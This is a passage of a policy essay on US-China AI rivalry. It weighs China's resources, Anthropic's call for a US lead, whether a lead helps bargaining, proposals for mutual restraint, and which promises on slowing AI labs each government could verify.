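- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
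- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese is the language of only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

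Qian also discusses commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Her argument is strongest on whether China could overtake the United States in frontier models during a slowdown, since none of these advantages would quickly give China the chips it lacks. It is weaker on national power, which may depend more on wide use of AI than on having the best model. But a US slowdown at the frontier would not stop American companies from adopting existing models.

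Anthropic did give a figure in May, calling for a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would cover the year or two of extra time that Amodei wanted in September, even if China did not slow down. He could have kept the figure as a limit, but "as large as possible" sets no limit and shifts his position from a limited lead towards supremacy.

Officials could answer Qian's question by first estimating how long the safety work would take. If they estimated six months and wanted to finish three months ahead of China, they would need a nine-month lead. If the work later proved to take longer, they would have to defend a new figure instead of just asking for a longer lead.

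### Whether a lead helps in negotiations

Supporters of a large US lead, including Anthropic, expect it to strengthen the US position in talks with China. A country that is far ahead can offer chips or access to its models in exchange for restraint, and its rival is unlikely to get a better deal by waiting. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If so, a wider gap might make China more willing to compromise.

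The opposite view is that rivals reach serious agreements only once their capabilities are comparable. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before the May summit, draws this conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons. China still reasons this way about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times reports that it refuses to negotiate three-way reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

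A large lead also makes the leader less willing to bargain. In September Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Anthropic's argument depends on the US government using its leverage to get a safety agreement, which Trump has shown little interest in doing.

The two countries would also have to decide whether an agreement should preserve the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries halved their pace, China would need 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level and would still be behind when it got there, so an equal slowdown favours the United States. A common ceiling favours China, because it would catch up in about six months if nobody built anything better than today's best American model. Both governments might accept a ceiling if they feared an accident more than they feared each other, but nothing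 they said in 2026 suggests that they do.

The record so far supports the view that serious limits require something close to parity. China has agreed to statements and a warning channel while behind the United States, so small agreements do not have to wait for parity. But export controls have not yet produced any known Chinese concession on AI development, and China threatened countermeasures in response to the November chip rule. Supporters of a large lead can reply that the United States has never been far enough ahead to test their theory.

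*Before parity* recommends using the time before China catches up to establish rules that would later bind both countries. It calls this "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" and proposes that the two governments should:

- rule out attacks on each other's civilian infrastructure
- allow a period for defenders to catch up when a new model passes a defined threshold, with China promising the same restraint if it takes the lead
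- deepen their cooperation only if China's behaviour in cyberspace measurably improves
- keep the most dangerous AI out of the hands of nonstate groups, partly through safeguards in hardware

The United States already helps defenders at home by giving them early access to models such as Mythos Preview. The essay proposes extending that help to China. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the software of a few important Chinese companies, such as those the rest of the economy depends on. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse, because an American company would learn where those companies were vulnerable.

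The promise of mutual restraint is the best of these proposals, because each country has a reason to want it whichever one is ahead, but the period of restraint would have to be short. Amodei expected other developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months, according to the essay, but Z.ai released a roughly comparable model after about four.

### What each government could check

If either government slowed its AI labs, it would want to check that the other had too, and some promises are much easier to check than others.

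| Promise | What the other government could check | What it could not easily check |
|---|---|---|
| People control nuclear decisions | Published policy | The software inside command systems |
| A person takes part in major military operations | Published rules | Whether that person had time to judge the machine's advice |
| Each side reports serious AI incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks | Accidents that stay inside a laboratory |
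| Neither side prepares attacks on civilian infrastructure | Intruders that it finds | Hidden access |
| Laboratories slow down | Large data centres, numbers of chips and the abilities of released models | Better algorithms and unreleased models |

Embedded evaluators could fill the most important gap, because they would see unreleased models and how a company trains them. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei writes that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. METR needed similar access to measure the speed-up at Anthropic.

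This arrangement would be much harder to extend to China. Neither government would readily admit the other's experts, because those experts would learn its secrets. Each country could appoint its own evaluators and share their conclusions, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American organisation's report on an American company, and vice versa.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would require less trust. If both countries used the same tests, each could run them on the other's released models and compare the results with what the developer had reported. A large difference would suggest that one side was testing badly or hiding something. Neither government could use the tests to find models the other had kept secret, so they would help verify promises about how safely laboratories release models, but not about how fast they develop them.
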